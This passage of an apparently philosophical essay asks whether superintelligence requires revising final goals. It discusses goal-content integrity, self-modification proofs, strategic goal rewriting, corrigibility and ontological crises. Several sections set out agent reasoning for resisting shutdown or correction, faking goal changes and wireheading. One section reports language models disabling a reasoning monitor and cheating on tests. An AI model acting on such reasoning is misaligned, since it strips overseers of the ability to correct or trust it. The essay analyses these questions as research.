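Weinbaum and Veitas consider whether a "universal goal" could remove the limitation by covering every possible goal, as Legg and Hutter's formula covers every computable environment. They reject the idea as absurd, because any action that served some of those goals would hinder others. A machine that tried both to fill the universe with paperclips and to rid it of them would make no progress on either. An agent therefore needs a particular point of view before it can act intelligently, and Weinbaum and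 Veitas want to count the process that forms this point of view as intelligent too.

They call this process open-ended intelligence. It begins with many interacting parts, and there may be no agent or goal among them. Some parts affect one another more often than they affect the rest, these links strengthen with repetition, and a boundary forms between this cluster of parts and its surroundings. In time the cluster may maintain itself, and then some things are good or bad for it. Their most important example is evolution. Nobody stated the problem of flight before there were wings, and we can identify it only by looking at the animals that solved it.

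Of the four abilities, open-ended intelligence most resembles inventing goals, except that no agent has to do the inventing. The term describes how agents come to exist, not a skill they have, so it makes little sense to ask whether a paperclip maximiser possesses it. Weinbaum and Veitas also present their concept as a complement to the usual concept of intelligence, so they can accept that the maximiser is intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense.

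Their concept is also too broad to determine what should be called "superintelligent". They attribute limited intelligence to rivers, galaxies and chemical compounds, because these too take shape through interactions among their parts. They are right that somebody or something has to form a problem before anyone can solve it, but it doesn't follow that the solver is less intelligent for having received the problem from elsewhere.

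### Totschnig and full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) focuses on the meaning of "autonomy". Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without human guidance, as a self-driving car does when it chooses how to reach an address. Philosophers usually mean more. For Kant, to be autonomous is to "give oneself the law", which Totschnig takes to mean choosing one's own goal or principle of action. He calls this full autonomy and argues that we cannot rule it out for machines.

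Totschnig makes a claim about which systems can exist. He argues against what he calls the finality argument, according to which a rational agent will never change its final goal because it judges every option, including a change of goal, by its current goal. He doesn't say that a machine without full autonomy would fail to be superintelligent.

Totschnig begins with two objections to the finality argument that he considers inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change what they live for, so perhaps machines could too. Defenders of the argument reply, much as Bostrom did, that such people may never have had a single final goal to change. The second is that the ability to reconsider one's goals seems to be "a hallmark of intelligence". Defenders reply that this may be a human peculiarity that we are projecting onto machines. Totschnig thinks both replies have some merit. *AI Must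 not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites his paper but gives the hallmark claim as a special reason for rejecting the finality argument, which puts more weight on the claim than he does.

Some writers see our flexibility as a weakness. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, suggests that people try out one aim after another because they cannot see clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. A paperclip maximiser would have a clear final goal and would not be distracted from it. The closest human comparison he can find is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin, so he isn't recommending such dedication as a way to live. Segerdahl (2022), in a research ethics blog post about Totschnig's paper, suspects that the whole discussion aims to project the right human self-image onto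 future machines, and asks whether that aim makes sense.

Totschnig rests his case on a third objection, that an agent's final goal is not separate from its understanding of the world. That understanding determines what the agent takes the goal to mean and whether it considers the goal valid. The point about meaning supports only reinterpretation, since an agent that reinterprets "paperclip" is still pursuing the goal it was given. Totschnig needs the point about validity to argue for full autonomy, because only that would lead an agent to replace its goal. The agent doesn't have to invent the new goal, since a machine that read about justice and decided to devote itself to it would still have given itself a law.

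*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats the ability to rebuild one's own goals and standards as indispensable to human-level autonomy. Its example is an agent that has acted on one system of rewards and must adapt to new values or social norms. But a fixed-goal optimiser could adapt to new norms too, if ignoring them would mean fewer paperclips. The example shows that a capable agent must be able to change its behaviour, and perhaps its subgoals, but not that it must be able to change its final goals.

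### Superwisdom

An argument that circulated online in 2025 goes further than any of these. On this view, telling better from worse is part of intelligence, and an intelligence that recognises objective value and acts on it is called "superwisdom". For a system to keep improving itself, it would have to use a single faculty to recognise patterns in logic, beauty and ethics. Such a system could not keep a goal that conflicted with the value it recognised, so a superintelligence would turn out benign without anyone having to make it so. For the argument to work, a system must replace its final goals but need not invent new ones, because the argument assumes that value already exists and can be discovered.

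Much of its evidence comes from geometry. Hexagonal cells divide a flat surface into equal areas with the least length of wall, and a sphere holds the most volume for its surface area. Any sufficiently capable mind would discover these facts, but they are facts about means. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to use less wall would build hexagonal storerooms without learning anything about whether paperclips are worth having.

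A machine cannot improve itself without some way of telling better designs from worse ones, and "makes more paperclips" is one such way. Concluding that the machine would become benevolent requires two further assumptions: that there are objective moral truths, and that any mind clever enough to grasp them would act on them. Both are old and contested claims in ethics, and facts about hexagons don't support either.

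### What open-endedness requires

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that an "artificial superhuman intelligence" would have to be open-ended, because people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through endless invention. Their term "open-endedness" resembles Weinbaum and Veitas's but has a more exact meaning.

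They define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of things, which they call artifacts, such as designs, proofs or strategies. After seeing the first *t* artifacts, the observer predicts what a later one, number *T*, will be like. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong this prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its expected value, which averages over any randomness in what the system produces. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

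- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T for which E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, an artifact that is harder to predict would always come later. Learnability means that studying more of the earlier artifacts always makes a given later one easier to predict.

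Suppose a paperclip maximiser keeps redesigning its factory. The first design contains one device, and each new design keeps all the earlier devices and adds one that the observer could not have guessed. She can predict only the devices she has already seen, so if the loss is the number of devices in design T that she fails to predict after studying the first t designs, ℓ(t, T) = T − t. After studying three designs, she will miss two devices in the fifth and seven in the tenth, so later designs surprise her more, as novelty requires. After studying eight, she will miss only two in the tenth, as learnability requires. The machine is open-ended as long as it keeps inventing devices, and its final goal never changes.

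Hughes and colleagues' first example also has a fixed goal. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, always had the goal of winning at Go, yet during its training it kept finding strategies that experts would not have predicted. People who studied those strategies won more often against it, but it went on finding new ones that beat them. Hughes and colleagues mention agents that set their own goals only as a "nuanced extension" of learning from rewards. In 2024 they said that the large general-purpose models of the day were not open-ended, because those models learned from fixed collections of data. They did not mention fixed goals as a reason.

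So an open-ended system must be inventive, but all its inventions can serve one goal. Open-endedness concerns what a system produces, while Deutsch and Totschnig are concerned with what it ultimately pursues. A fixed goal might still make a system less inventive in practice. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective without making it less open-ended. Experiments, rather than definitions, would have to show whether this limits what fixed-goal optimisers can do.

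Defining superintelligence in terms of open-endedness is awkward because open-endedness depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs novel but can learn nothing from them, while an alien expert understands them all and finds nothing new. Of the three observers, only an engineering student, who finds the designs new and can learn from them, would call the system open-ended. A machine might therefore stop being open-ended for us because it had advanced beyond our ability to follow, and it would be odd to stop calling it superintelligent at that point. Hughes and colleagues allow other observers, including the system itself, but then we would have to decide which observer counts.

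### An agent that draws its goals from an urn

Changing final goals often does not by itself make a system more intelligent. A brilliant planner could pick a new final goal at random every morning, so that it makes paperclips on Monday, plants a forest on Tuesday and pulps the forest to make wallpaper on Wednesday. It would replace its final goal 365 times a year, far more often than any person does, without becoming any better at planning or at judging which goals to adopt.

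The capacity to replace one's final goal is not enough for superintelligence. If it were, this machine would have a better claim to superintelligence than the paperclip maximiser. Yet the machine is no wiser, and it is probably less effective over any period longer than a day, since each morning it may start to undo its previous work.

If we treat its daily goals as artifacts in Hughes and colleagues' sense, the sequence of goals is not open-ended, and that would still be true if a stranger kept refilling the urn with his own slips. Hughes and colleagues describe a television that shows random noise. Once a viewer has learned the odds of each pattern, the noise offers nothing new, and the same is true of an urn whose slips never change. They also describe a television that somebody keeps switching to an arbitrary channel. Each switch surprises the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help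 predict the next one. The refilled urn would have the same problem.

When a woman gives up politics for her family, her friends may be surprised, but they can often see afterwards how the change followed from what she had learned or come to feel. The urn machine's slips for Monday and Tuesday have no such connection, and predictability alone would not supply it. A machine that worked through the dictionary, making abacuses one day and accordions the next, would be easy to predict but no wiser than the urn machine. The change has to come from the agent's own reflection, which must be capable of going well or badly.

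### The standard for a better goal

Reflection can go well or badly only if the agent has some standard. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a machine considering a switch from paperclips to thumbtacks needs a criterion for deciding which goal is better.

*First Response* makes the same point with a student who is wondering whether to become a doctor. He asks whether he would be happy, how much he would earn, and whether he could save more lives by working in finance and donating to fight malaria. He may realise that he chose medicine only to win his parents' love, and decide that he doesn't want to live that way. Each of these criticisms depends on something else he cares about. If a stranger urges him to spend his life painting things orange because there would then be more orange things,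 he can agree that there would be and still have no reason to do it. He can also question his other concerns, for example by asking why he wants money, but he will have to appeal to further concerns to answer.

Making goal revision part of superintelligence raises a problem. If an agent has a standard that its reflection never changes, that standard looks like its real final goal, and whatever it revised was only a means. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, Louise Dennis (2020) describes a machine that maximises paperclips because a higher-level function tells it to serve humanity. When it judges that there are enough paperclips, it starts to maximise something else. The machine appears to have changed its goal, but the higher-level function has stayed the same. Totschnig proposes that agents judge their goals by their values, and Dennis suspects that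 he would not count such a hierarchy as full autonomy. She is not sure that he would be right, since most people would consider a machine autonomous enough if it took up and dropped projects for the good of humanity.

If the agent has no standard, the new goal is no better than the old one in its own view, and the change is drift. Drift can be gradual. Weinbaum and Veitas describe "fluid identities", systems that gain and lose parts a few at a time, so that they hardly change from one stage to the next but may end up radically different. A machine's final goal might shift like this over centuries. Such a slow change would be harder to notice, but the machine would still have no reason for it.

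The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors put the opposing intuition to Häggström by asking why the paperclip maximiser, with its supreme intelligence, couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental measure, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by that measure, and then to pursue that instead.

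This is correct as a point about words, since a machine that reasoned its way to a new final goal was never a fixed-goal optimiser, but it is weaker as an argument about which machines are possible. Häggström admits that it has "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

His answer also proves too much. We could say that the urn machine has always had one goal, to do whatever the day's slip says. With enough ingenuity, we can describe any history of changing goals as the pursuit of a single goal with a complicated timetable. If every history fits this description, we can't predict anything about what the machine will do from the claim that its final goal never changed.

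Yudkowsky's rule that crediting something with a goal should shorten our description of what happens helps here too. If we can write down the machine's measure of worth beforehand and use it to predict that the machine will switch to ecosystems and not to thumbtacks, then Häggström's description explains the switch, and we have good reason to call the measure the real final goal. But if we can fill in the measure only after seeing what the machine switched to, the description just restates that it switched.

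Häggström's paper also describes a more useful way to think about this, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Each possible final goal is a point in a space, and an agent's changing goal is a path through it. The path might settle at a point or wander forever, and there might be a huge number of points where such paths can settle, or only one. This picture allows for agents whose final goals really do change, with no hidden goal steering them. It doesn't show whether an agent whose path has settled is any wiser than it was at the start.

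### Deliberating about ends without a highest goal

The dilemma is older than AI. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Several modern philosophers have argued that we can also reason about ends, without deriving them all from one higher goal.

Aurel Kolnai took this position in his early 1960s essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*. He argued that in serious choices, people weigh ends against one another. A man who must choose between a career abroad and caring for his sick father is usually deciding how much each matters to him, not calculating which would produce more of some third thing. He may not have known how much each mattered before he had to choose.

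This matches experience, and it undermines the assumption that all reasoning about what to do starts from a single ranking. But Kolnai's deliberator has more than one end. A paperclip maximiser has nothing to weigh against paperclips, so it could agree with everything in the essay without changing what it does.

Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to be ruled by the craving. He can therefore reject one of his own motives, which Häggström's picture of single-minded dedication does not allow for. But someone can ask whether he should endorse the second desire, and then a third. Frankfurt answered that the questioning can stop when a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire. This may well describe how people stop, but it concedes much of the objector's point, because reflection then ends at a commitment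 that no further reason supports.

Frankfurt gives a better reply in his later work on the usefulness of final ends, where he argues that we need things to pursue for their own sake because without them we would have nothing worthwhile to do. A retired judge might take up gardening because she needs an occupation, and come to love the garden for itself. The standard she used to choose gardening hasn't changed, but gardening is no longer just a means of satisfying it. So an agent can use a fixed standard to acquire a new final goal, and the first half of the dilemma rests on the false assumption that whatever the standard selects must remain a means. The maximiser could in principle acquire a new final goal this way, such as a love of gardens, but only if having that goal would yield more paperclips.

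Henry Richardson gave the fullest account in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). We can make a vague end more specific, as when a father decides that being a good parent includes telling his children the truth. If this conflicts with another of his ends, he can adjust either one, looking for the set of ends that fits together best. He may revise any of his ends this way, though he must always rely on some while he reconsiders others. *First Response* allows for the same possibility when it says that the reasons for our goals must end either in terminal goals or in goals that support one another.

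I don't think coherence is then the father's fixed final goal, though an objector might say so. He isn't trying to create as much coherence as possible, and he would not swap his children for a simpler set of commitments that fitted together better. Coherence guides how he revises his ends much as consistency guides how a physicist revises her theories, and we don't conclude from this that consistency is all she wants to know about.

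Richardson's reply therefore shows that an agent can revise its final ends for reasons without a single fixed goal guiding the revision. It doesn't show that the revised ends will be good, since they depend on the ends the agent started with, and a fanatic's ends may support one another perfectly. The reply also doesn't help an agent with only one end, because a single goal that is clear enough to act on has no other goal to conflict with.

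Someone can still reserve the word "superintelligent" for minds that revise their ends in Richardson's way. The paperclip maximiser would then be excluded because it started with only one end, not because of a mistake in its reasoning. Anyone who prefers this definition has to explain why the ends a mind starts with should count towards its intelligence.

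## Why an agent would keep its final goal, and when it would change it

Several writers argue that an agent with a single final goal would have no reason to doubt it and would usually protect it from change, including changes the agent could easily make itself. Bostrom calls this instrumental goal "goal-content integrity".

### The argument for keeping the goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro expected almost all advanced systems to protect their utility functions from modification, though he discussed exceptional systems that would want to modify theirs. Bostrom took up the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. For example, most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we would not usually say they have a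 drive to do it.

Suppose an agent can replace its final goal with a new one. If it is a good planner, it will decide like this:

1. It predicts how it would act in future with its present goal, and how it would act with the new one.
2. It predicts what would happen in the world in each case.
3. It ranks these outcomes by its present goal, because that is the only goal it has when it makes the choice.
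4. It takes the option that leads to the outcome it ranks higher.

An agent usually achieves more of something if it goes on trying to achieve it, so keeping the goal usually wins.

A paperclip maximiser might consider devoting itself to wetlands instead. If it keeps its goal, it expects an 80% chance of making 10 billion paperclips and a 20% chance that people will switch it off after the first billion. That comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 billion expected paperclips. If it changes its goal, it expects no interference, but it would make only half a billion paperclips, which it would sell to buy marshland. It keeps its goal because doing so leads to more expected paperclips.

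The maximiser might have a third option, which is to adopt a compromise goal that values both paperclips and wetlands. People wouldn't switch it off, and it would make 4 billion paperclips, still fewer than the 8.2 billion expected if it keeps its old goal. But if the chance of being switched off is *p*, keeping the old goal yields an expected 10 − 9*p* billion. This falls below 4 billion once *p* is above two thirds, and the same reasoning then favours changing the goal.

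Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity, which means keeping the same final goals, is in a sense more fundamental to an agent than survival. A program can copy itself or move to another computer, so the fate of any particular body may not matter to its goals. A paperclip maximiser should accept deletion if a more capable paperclip maximiser will replace it, but it should resist an edit that changes its goal to protecting marshes, even if it would keep running.

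### Three ways of evaluating the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for some agents. As in Legg and Hutter's set-up, the agent and its environment take turns, but here each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the agent's utility function for the next step. The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real machine could do.

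At each step, the utility function gives a number from 0 to 1. The agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, which is also between 0 and 1:

value of the future = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

If γ is 0.9 and the utility is the same at every step, this sum is ten times that utility.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and gets a reward for winning. The agent finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it expects to average 0.6 per step if it leaves its utility function alone. If it enters the command, its later self will have no reason to play well, and will average only 0.1 as judged by the original function. Whether it enters the command depends on how it evaluates the steps that follow:

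| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | How it expects to choose its later actions | Value of keeping the function | Value of entering the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either way | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | As it would now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | As its modified self would | 6 | 1 |

A hedonistic agent enters the command because it will then be perfectly satisfied with every position on the board. Everitt and colleagues prove that this kind of change is optimal for hedonistic agents in general. Afterwards, the agent might be indifferent to being shut down, or it might care only about surviving to enjoy its score. The researchers worry most about the second case, because such an agent could be hard to stop.

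An ignorant agent doesn't take into account that changing its utility function will change what it does later. It therefore rates keeping and changing its utility function equally, and may do either. The danger is that it will damage itself by accident. One of the paper's examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its own computer.

A realistic agent predicts that entering the command would make its later self worse at chess. It judges this result by its current utility function, so it does not enter the command. It may still rewrite parts of itself, for example to run faster, but Everitt and colleagues prove that any new policy it adopts will still choose the actions that are best by its original utility function.

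Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for agents that modify themselves only if they expect a strict improvement. Under that rule, even an ignorant agent would not change its utility function, because it expects the same value either way. Everitt and colleagues drop the rule and let agents break ties arbitrarily. Their realistic agents still remain safe, because a harmful change is never tied for best.

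A defender of goal-content integrity could reply that the hedonistic agent never changed its final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* argues this about a similar case, a machine that tampers with the internal meter recording its progress, and says the machine's goal was always a high reading on the meter. This is a reasonable description, because it would have let us predict the tampering. But it doesn't solve the engineers' problem, because they specified a goal about chess and built a machine that gives up chess as soon as it can.

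### What the result assumes

The model assumes that the agent knows how each of its actions would modify it. A real machine might have to learn this, and could damage its goal before it had learned enough. It might also refuse to improve itself if it couldn't predict the effects of an upgrade. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone else changes the agent's utility function.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's utility can depend on what happens in the world but not on which modifications it has made to itself, and that those modifications can affect the observations it expects only through what it later does. So in this model, nobody can look inside the agent, see that its goal has changed and treat it differently. People did this in the wetlands example, which is why a high enough risk of being switched off could make changing the goal worthwhile.

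The theorem also does not cover tampering with evidence. The realistic chess player keeps its utility function, but it might still hack the chess program to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because the agent would be corrupting the evidence its utility function receives, not the function itself. Nor does the theorem apply to ordinary learning. A program that plays better after a thousand games may be following the same rule throughout, one that specifies what to do after each possible history.

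A realistic agent would resist corrections even when its designers had specified the wrong utility function, and it would also resist some methods of improving its goal from within. Suppose engineers build a machine whose utility function changes as it learns more about human values. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with this design has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because later changes to its utility function would lead to worse results by its present one. Giving a machine the ability to revise its final goal may therefore not be enough to make it wiser, since a machine that planned well enough might remove that ability.

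### The exceptions Bostrom allows

Bostrom lists four reasons why an agent might deliberately change its final goals, two of which involve other agents. If suppliers don't trust a machine to keep its side of a bargain, it might make honouring its past commitments a final goal and let them verify the change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives nearly the same example. Other agents may also simply care what the machine's goals are, which gives it a reason to change them to please or spite those agents.

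The other two reasons would apply even if the machine were alone. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent moved by compassion. Or part of its utility function might take a lot of resources to store and be very unlikely to affect any decision. For example, a paperclip maximiser might delete a long clause about how to count paperclips that fall into black holes to save memory.

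Bostrom adds in a footnote that some agents might change their goals if they believe there are others like them elsewhere in the universe. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal towards the others, because that would be evidence that they had done the same. He notes that it might get the same result by acting altruistically each time without changing its goal.

None of these exceptions contradicts Everitt and colleagues' theorem. Suppliers who respond to the machine's goal violate the assumption about observations, and a machine that cares what its own goals are violates the assumption about utility. The model also does not account for the memory the machine uses.

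People seem to change their final goals more readily than this list would suggest. Bostrom describes someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, and predicts that they will come to love the child for its own sake. He suggests that this person may already value becoming someone who loves a child that way, or may value the experience of being a parent, which involves acquiring the new goal.

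### Gaining by rewriting the goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström think the exceptions that involve other agents could be common enough to limit the orthogonality thesis. They distinguish two readings of it:

- Strong orthogonality: in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
- Weak orthogonality: for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible.

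They accept the weak form but object to the strong form. In some environments, they argue, an agent intelligent enough to understand its situation will rewrite its goal, so the goal comes to depend on the agent's intelligence.

They give three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where an agent would change its utility function: the agent expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

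One of their cases is a negotiation in which two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. If one agent's utility function rates any share below $80 as a disaster, and the other agent knows this, the other will probably settle for $20. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 100 paperclips for each dollar and would otherwise have agreed to an even split. If it changes its utility function in this way and the other agent settles, it gets 8,000 paperclips instead of 5,000. But if both agents make the same change, they both get nothing.

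In another case, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It rewrites its utility function, where they can see it, so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. When the enemies arrive, they make as many green paperclips as they can. The result is terrible by the new utility function, but the world contains more paperclips, which is what the original machine wanted.

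An agent that changes its goal for strategic reasons may lose control over later changes. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. To make it binding, each changes its goal to give half the weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose a war would leave 2 billion of each item, while joining the third machine would leave 10 billion thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared goal, war is worth 2 billion (half of 2 plus half of 2) and joining is worth 5 billion, so both allies agree to join. The former paperclip maximiser has now voluntarily adopted a goal hostile to paperclips, though each change was rational by the goal it had at the time.

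The machine could have protected itself by agreeing to the first change only with a clause that forbade later changes that were worse for paperclips. But a clause that helps a machine return to its old goal also gives its allies a reason not to trust it. Every strategic change of goal has this problem. Pretending to change would serve the old goal even better, so others would look for evidence that is hard to fake. They might even suspect that the machine had hidden a program to restore the old goal later.

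How much pressure a machine faces to change its goal depends on its rivals. If it quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else, it has little to gain by changing its goal to influence them, and Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström agree that the full orthogonality thesis applies. At the other extreme, they imagine many machines with the same technology competing for scarce resources, with no way to agree on limits, where falling even slightly behind is fatal. They expect the survivors' utility functions to end up placing almost all their weight on influencing one another. This outcome requires all of these conditions, and it would arise partly because machines that kept their old goals would not survive.

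These cases probably do not refute even the strong form. When the maximiser decides to rewrite its goal, it is already intelligent and still has the goal of making paperclips, so the two can evidently coexist in that environment, at least for a while. The cases count against strong orthogonality only if "compatible" means that the combination would last. Bostrom's own thesis concerns what could "in principle" be combined, which is closer to the weak form, and these cases do not affect it.

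### An ultimatum with 10¹⁷ paperclips

Häggström gives a starker example in his reply to Müller and Cannon. A more intelligent and powerful machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. It threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal to ecosystem preservation. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, and the two will preserve ecosystems together elsewhere.

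The maximiser compares the paperclips it expects from each answer and rewrites its goal because it expects more paperclips that way. It does so without concluding that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, and it would have accepted a new goal of destroying ecosystems on the same terms. An onlooker who saw only the result might think it had come to understand the value of nature. Häggström thinks a superintelligent machine would rarely or never change its final goal except in special strategic situations like this one.

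Whether the maximiser obeys also depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to turn beliefs and goals into choices. Causal decision theory compares what each answer would cause, while evidential decision theory compares what the agent should expect to be true given each answer. Häggström notes that the maximiser would obey under either theory. The captor has already made the threat by the time the maximiser has to answer, and obeying leads to many more paperclips.

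To him, the ultimatum doesn't seem to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares. Such an agent treats its choice as the output of a general procedure that others may be able to predict. It considers what would follow from each possible output, including how others would act if they predicted it. The captor has read the maximiser's code, so it can predict the maximiser's answer before making the threat. If the captor predicts a refusal, it may see no point in threatening the maximiser.

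Suppose the maximiser would make 10²⁰ paperclips if left alone. If its procedure is to obey, it receives the ultimatum and ends up with 10¹⁷. If its procedure is to refuse, and the captor attacks anyway with probability *q*, it can expect (1 − *q*) × 10²⁰. Refusing is better as long as *q* is below 0.999.

It may not be below 0.999, though. A machine devoted to ecosystems has good reason to smash a paperclip maximiser whatever the maximiser answers, and then a policy of refusing would gain nothing. So whether functional decision theory recommends refusing depends on how the captor would treat an agent it expected to refuse.

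### Goals built to accept updates

The kidnapped maximiser accepts a new goal because somebody offers it something in return. Engineers would prefer a machine that lets them correct its goal without a reward and doesn't scheme to prevent the correction. Researchers call such a machine "corrigible". *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first released October 2025) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself.

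In his example, an agent on a grid must reach a target. On the way, it has to cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. The obvious fixes fail. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse a request, it takes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

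Hudson's construction gives the agent a free choice, with every action, to accept or refuse updates. Since refusing costs nothing, the agent has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. The construction then replaces the original goal with a new reward:

reward for an action = long-run value of that action under the original goal, as if the agent refused updates, + a small bonus if it accepts them

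The agent is also myopic, meaning it cares only about the reward for its present action. It therefore gains nothing from keeping its goal.

Suppose the direct route is worth 10 to the original goal if the agent refuses to shut down, but only 4 if it accepts, because it may never arrive. Pressing the button first is worth 8 either way, since the detour takes time. With a bonus of 1, the rewards are:

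| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 4 | 11 |
| Press the button first and refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first and accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

The designers wanted the agent to go directly and to accept any request to change or stop, and the new goal favours both. The original goal also favours going directly, but it favours refusing such requests. The agent therefore takes the same route under either goal and loses no performance until somebody asks it to change or stop.

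The proof of corrigibility covers only goals that Hudson calls "basic", which place no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. It would not cover a machine that wanted above all to keep valuing paperclips. The proof also covers only updates that arrive through designated channels, so the agent may still resist a thief who tries to reprogram it. Interfering with those channels must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise it has no reason to avoid blocking updates.

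The claim about performance also requires that the same action have the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent has. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption about observations, and both assumptions would fail if people responded to the machine's goal. Hudson expects such responses to favour the corrigible machine, since people are likely to cooperate more readily with a machine they can correct.

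Hudson tested the construction on small neural networks in grid worlds. In the shutdown experiment, agents that crossed a certain tile received a shutdown request 90% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal shut down on request in about 90% of runs, so they accepted nearly every request. Agents trained in four other ways, including with extra rewards for shutting down, did so in fewer than 10% of runs.

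He also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. He warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When he told the models that their goal was to pass the tests, and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When he gave them the transformed version of that goal, this fell to 1%. But the models had only read a description of the new goal in their instructions, so the result may reflect their willingness to follow instructions and doesn't show what a model trained on the goal would do.

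The models with the transformed goal still tried to cheat on the tests about 92% of the time. Hudson's method makes a machine accept correction but doesn't improve its goal in the meantime, and the machine could do great damage before anyone asked it to stop. It could also block an update by accident. Hudson extends the method to any new machines that the agent builds, but this assumes the designers can identify which actions would create an incorrigible machine.

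A corrigible machine can still be a fixed-goal optimiser, because an engineer replaces its goal. The machine need not agree that the goal was mistaken. The realistic chess player and Hudson's agent could be equally good at predicting the future, yet the chess player would protect its goal and Hudson's agent would give its goal up on request. How long a goal lasts therefore depends on how the agent evaluates its future and how others respond to the agent, as well as on the agent's intelligence and what the goal is about.

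Anyone who treats goal revision as a mark of superintelligence would still have to find out why the machine changed its goal. It may have judged the old goal to be wrong, or it may only have accepted a bribe, entered a command that made the goal easier to satisfy, or let an engineer install an update.

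## Whether a goal can stay fixed while the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent that protects its final goal from every edit still has to work out what the goal refers to. Its designers state the goal in terms of a model of the world, including an ontology (a list of the kinds of things that exist). A very intelligent agent will learn things its designers didn't know and replace that model with a better one, which may contain nothing that obviously matches the words in the goal.

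*Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical household robot that collects spare change. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, and its utility function assigns values to arrangements of them. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function takes objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model contains none.

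The post takes the term "ontological crisis" from de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its designers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case it has to translate its goal before it can plan again.

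Both machines have to reinterpret their goals, which differs from revising them because neither machine has decided that its goal was bad. But a loose enough reinterpretation could leave little of the original goal.

### What counts as a paperclip

A goal can be unclear even before the agent learns any new physics. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) asks whether a paperclip maximiser would count staples or C-clamps as paperclips. Petersen also asks about clips so flimsy that they would snap when used, clips that exist only in a computer simulation, and clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold anything we would call paper.

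The answers greatly affect what a maximiser does. An ordinary paperclip is about 3 centimetres long, 1.5 million times the length of the tiny one. If the two have the same shape, the steel in one ordinary paperclip would make about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ tiny ones, so a machine that counts the tiny ones will make almost no other kind.

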